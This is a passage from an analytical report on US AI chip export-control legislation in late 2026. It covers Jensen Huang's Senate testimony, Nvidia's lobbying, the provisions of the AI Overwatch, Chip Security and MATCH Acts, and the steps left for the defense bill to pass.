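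Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how Nvidia oversees companies that rent out its chips, including to users who may have links to China's military. Huang replied that those users are "not my customers" and that identifying them is "a real problem for the world, for us". His answer supports Janet Egan and James Sanders's criticism of the January rule. If Nvidia has trouble finding out who uses its chips in friendly countries, it will probably have more trouble in China. BIS officials would face the same difficulty when certifying a buyer under the AI Overwatch Act.

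Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why Huang wanted to sell chips to China if he accepted that Beijing was a threat. He answered that American companies should be able to compete abroad with older generations of their technology when the government permits it. Britt called this position "totally unacceptable".

Their disagreement is close to the central question about the H200. Huang's condition is that the government must permit the sales, but this does not settle the question, because the dispute over the AI Overwatch Act is about which part of the government should decide.

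### Nvidia's position before and after

Banks asked Huang about Nvidia's 2025 campaign against the GAIN AI Act, which Banks had sponsored. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal.

This exchange is weak evidence that Nvidia had changed sides. Banks attributed support to Huang, who neither confirmed nor denied it in his reported answer. Banks had also sponsored the GAIN AI Act and the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, and it is unclear from his question which one Huang now supposedly favored. The $5 million probably includes lobbying on other subjects, because federal lobbying reports give a company's total spending for each quarter and do not divide it by bill.

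On September 30, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. In November, a former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia for several months told Reuters that Nvidia was considered the biggest opponent of both the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

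| Subject | Before the scandal | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's role in chip exports | In January, Huang wanted the Commerce Department to remain the only enforcer | Banks suggested that Huang now supported legislation; Huang's reported reply did not confirm it |
| Selling older chips to China | Huang had lobbied for H200 sales | Huang still supported such sales if the government permits them |
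| Smuggling | Nvidia denied it was happening until the 2025 indictments | Huang believed it was happening, beyond Nvidia's own customers |
| Tracking chips abroad | Nvidia opposed the Chip Security Act, according to the former staff member | Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use tracking software |

The last row refers to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software that helps verify which chips a customer has and where they are, and can track processors for US government audits. On November 30, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would necessarily accept it. That is one argument for a legal requirement, because a company has less reason to insist on tracking if it loses sales by doing so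 and its competitors don't have to.

Nvidia therefore conceded most clearly on smuggling and tracking. Huang had changed his position much less on licensed sales to China, the main subject of the AI Overwatch Act. The day before the hearing, ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) described him as "standing firm". Nvidia also had less to lose from the bill than in January, because it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

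### Why Scott's approval mattered

Shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott agreed to let the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act go into the defense bill. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, reported that he had signaled support for the measures "for the first time". He made the decision before Huang testified publicly, so the testimony cannot have caused it.

The Armed Services committees lead work on the defense bill. Negotiators customarily seek agreement from the leaders of the committees responsible for a measure from another field before adding it, in this case House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Three of those four leaders, Mast, Meeks and Warren, already backed the AI Overwatch Act, but Scott had not.

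According to Faisal, who drew partly on Bloomberg's reporting, House and Senate leaders had also agreed to include the three bills, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. When Banks made his announcement in July, the act was in a package of amendments that the Senate had not adopted. By December, the leaders of both chambers had accepted it for the text on which Congress would take its final votes.

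In his opening statement, Scott cited reports that American chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said. Taken literally, that would rule out the H200 sales that Trump had allowed, though the bill Scott had just approved would leave them possible.

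### What the package was said to contain

The table compares Mast's June 27 text of the AI Overwatch Act with Faisal's description of the version in the December talks.

| Provision | Mast's text, June 27 | Version in the talks, as described on December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Blackwell-class chips | No end date | At least 18 months |
| Other advanced chips, such as the H200 | Notice, usually a 30-day wait, and a joint resolution without a fast track | A 30-day window for Congress to block licenses |
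| Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad | No restriction | Covered |
| Existing licenses | Canceled | Not described |
| Freeze on new licenses until a strategy reaches Congress | Yes | Not described |
| License exemption for trusted American operators | Yes | Not described |

The last three rows do not show that negotiators had removed anything, since a short news article would not list every provision. But the questions they raise matter most to Nvidia in the short term, because without the cancellation and the freeze, it could keep using the licenses it already had.

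Congress's power during the 30-day window is also unclear. The Senate bill of April 30 had a waiting period but no joint resolution. If the December text lets Congress "block" a license rather than just delay it, negotiators must have taken the joint resolution from one of the House versions. A few senators could force a vote on a sale only if negotiators also restored the fast track from December 2025.

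Negotiators had compromised on the MATCH Act, which would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier version would have banned servicing of restricted machines in China, but the new one would let ASML and others service them with American permission. Chip factories depend on this servicing because their machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. A licensing system lets officials cut off selected factories, but also lets a president relax the limits as part of a trade deal.

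The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Warren summarized its aim by saying that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The bill may require less than she described, because a company could monitor its inventory without putting a tracking system on every chip.

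### Where the bill stood on December 6

The final text of the defense bill was not yet public on December 4. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote that congressional leaders might release it within days. Reports that it contained the AI Overwatch Act therefore came from lawmakers and people close to the talks.

On Sunday, December 6, Banks's office released remarks in which he urged the Senate to pass the defense bill, with its export controls, without delay. Banks described the chip measures as already "baked into" the bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He also said that over 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China, citing a new survey by the Ronald Reagan Institute. In that survey, 57 percent of respondents favored strict limits on those sales and 36 percent opposed them. On a broader question, 64 percent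 said chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI first, while 24 percent preferred to let American companies sell abroad.

Trump had made no reported commitment to sign or veto the chip provisions. During the hearing he posted that the government's investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The post did not address the bill. A White House spokesman, Matthew Middleton, told Newsweek that the administration had been "very consistent" in wanting the most advanced chips to go to American innovators instead of "Chinese shell companies". That position is compatible with a ban on Blackwell sales, but it leaves open whether Trump would accept congressional review of H200 sales.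 Middleton's statement also did not withdraw the White House's August opposition to all three bills.

The bill still had to pass these steps:

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| House vote on the final text | A majority, or two thirds if leaders use a shortcut that avoids a separate rule for debate |
| Senate vote to end debate | 60 votes |
| Senate vote on passage | A majority |
| Decision by the president | A signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto |

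Both chambers would have to pass the same text, so the House's July vote did not count toward final passage. The SAVE Act in the House version, or Senate Democrats' objections over Iran and spending, could still hold up the chip provisions even if nobody objected to those provisions.

Attaching the act to the defense bill makes the act harder to veto. Trump could reject a separate chip bill without affecting anything else, but vetoing the defense bill would also block its military policies. He has vetoed an annual defense bill before, on December 23, 2020, over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, two days before that Congress ended.

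The calendar was similar in 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill reached Trump after December 22, his ten days to act, not counting Sundays, would run past January 3. He could then kill it by leaving it unsigned, and Congress would have no chance to override him.

The Banking Committee scheduled a hearing with Lutnick for December 17 and authorized a subpoena in case he did not come. Lutnick wrote on X that he would attend. Senators could ask him how his department had supervised Nvidia's sales and how it would carry out the AI Overwatch Act if Congress passed it.
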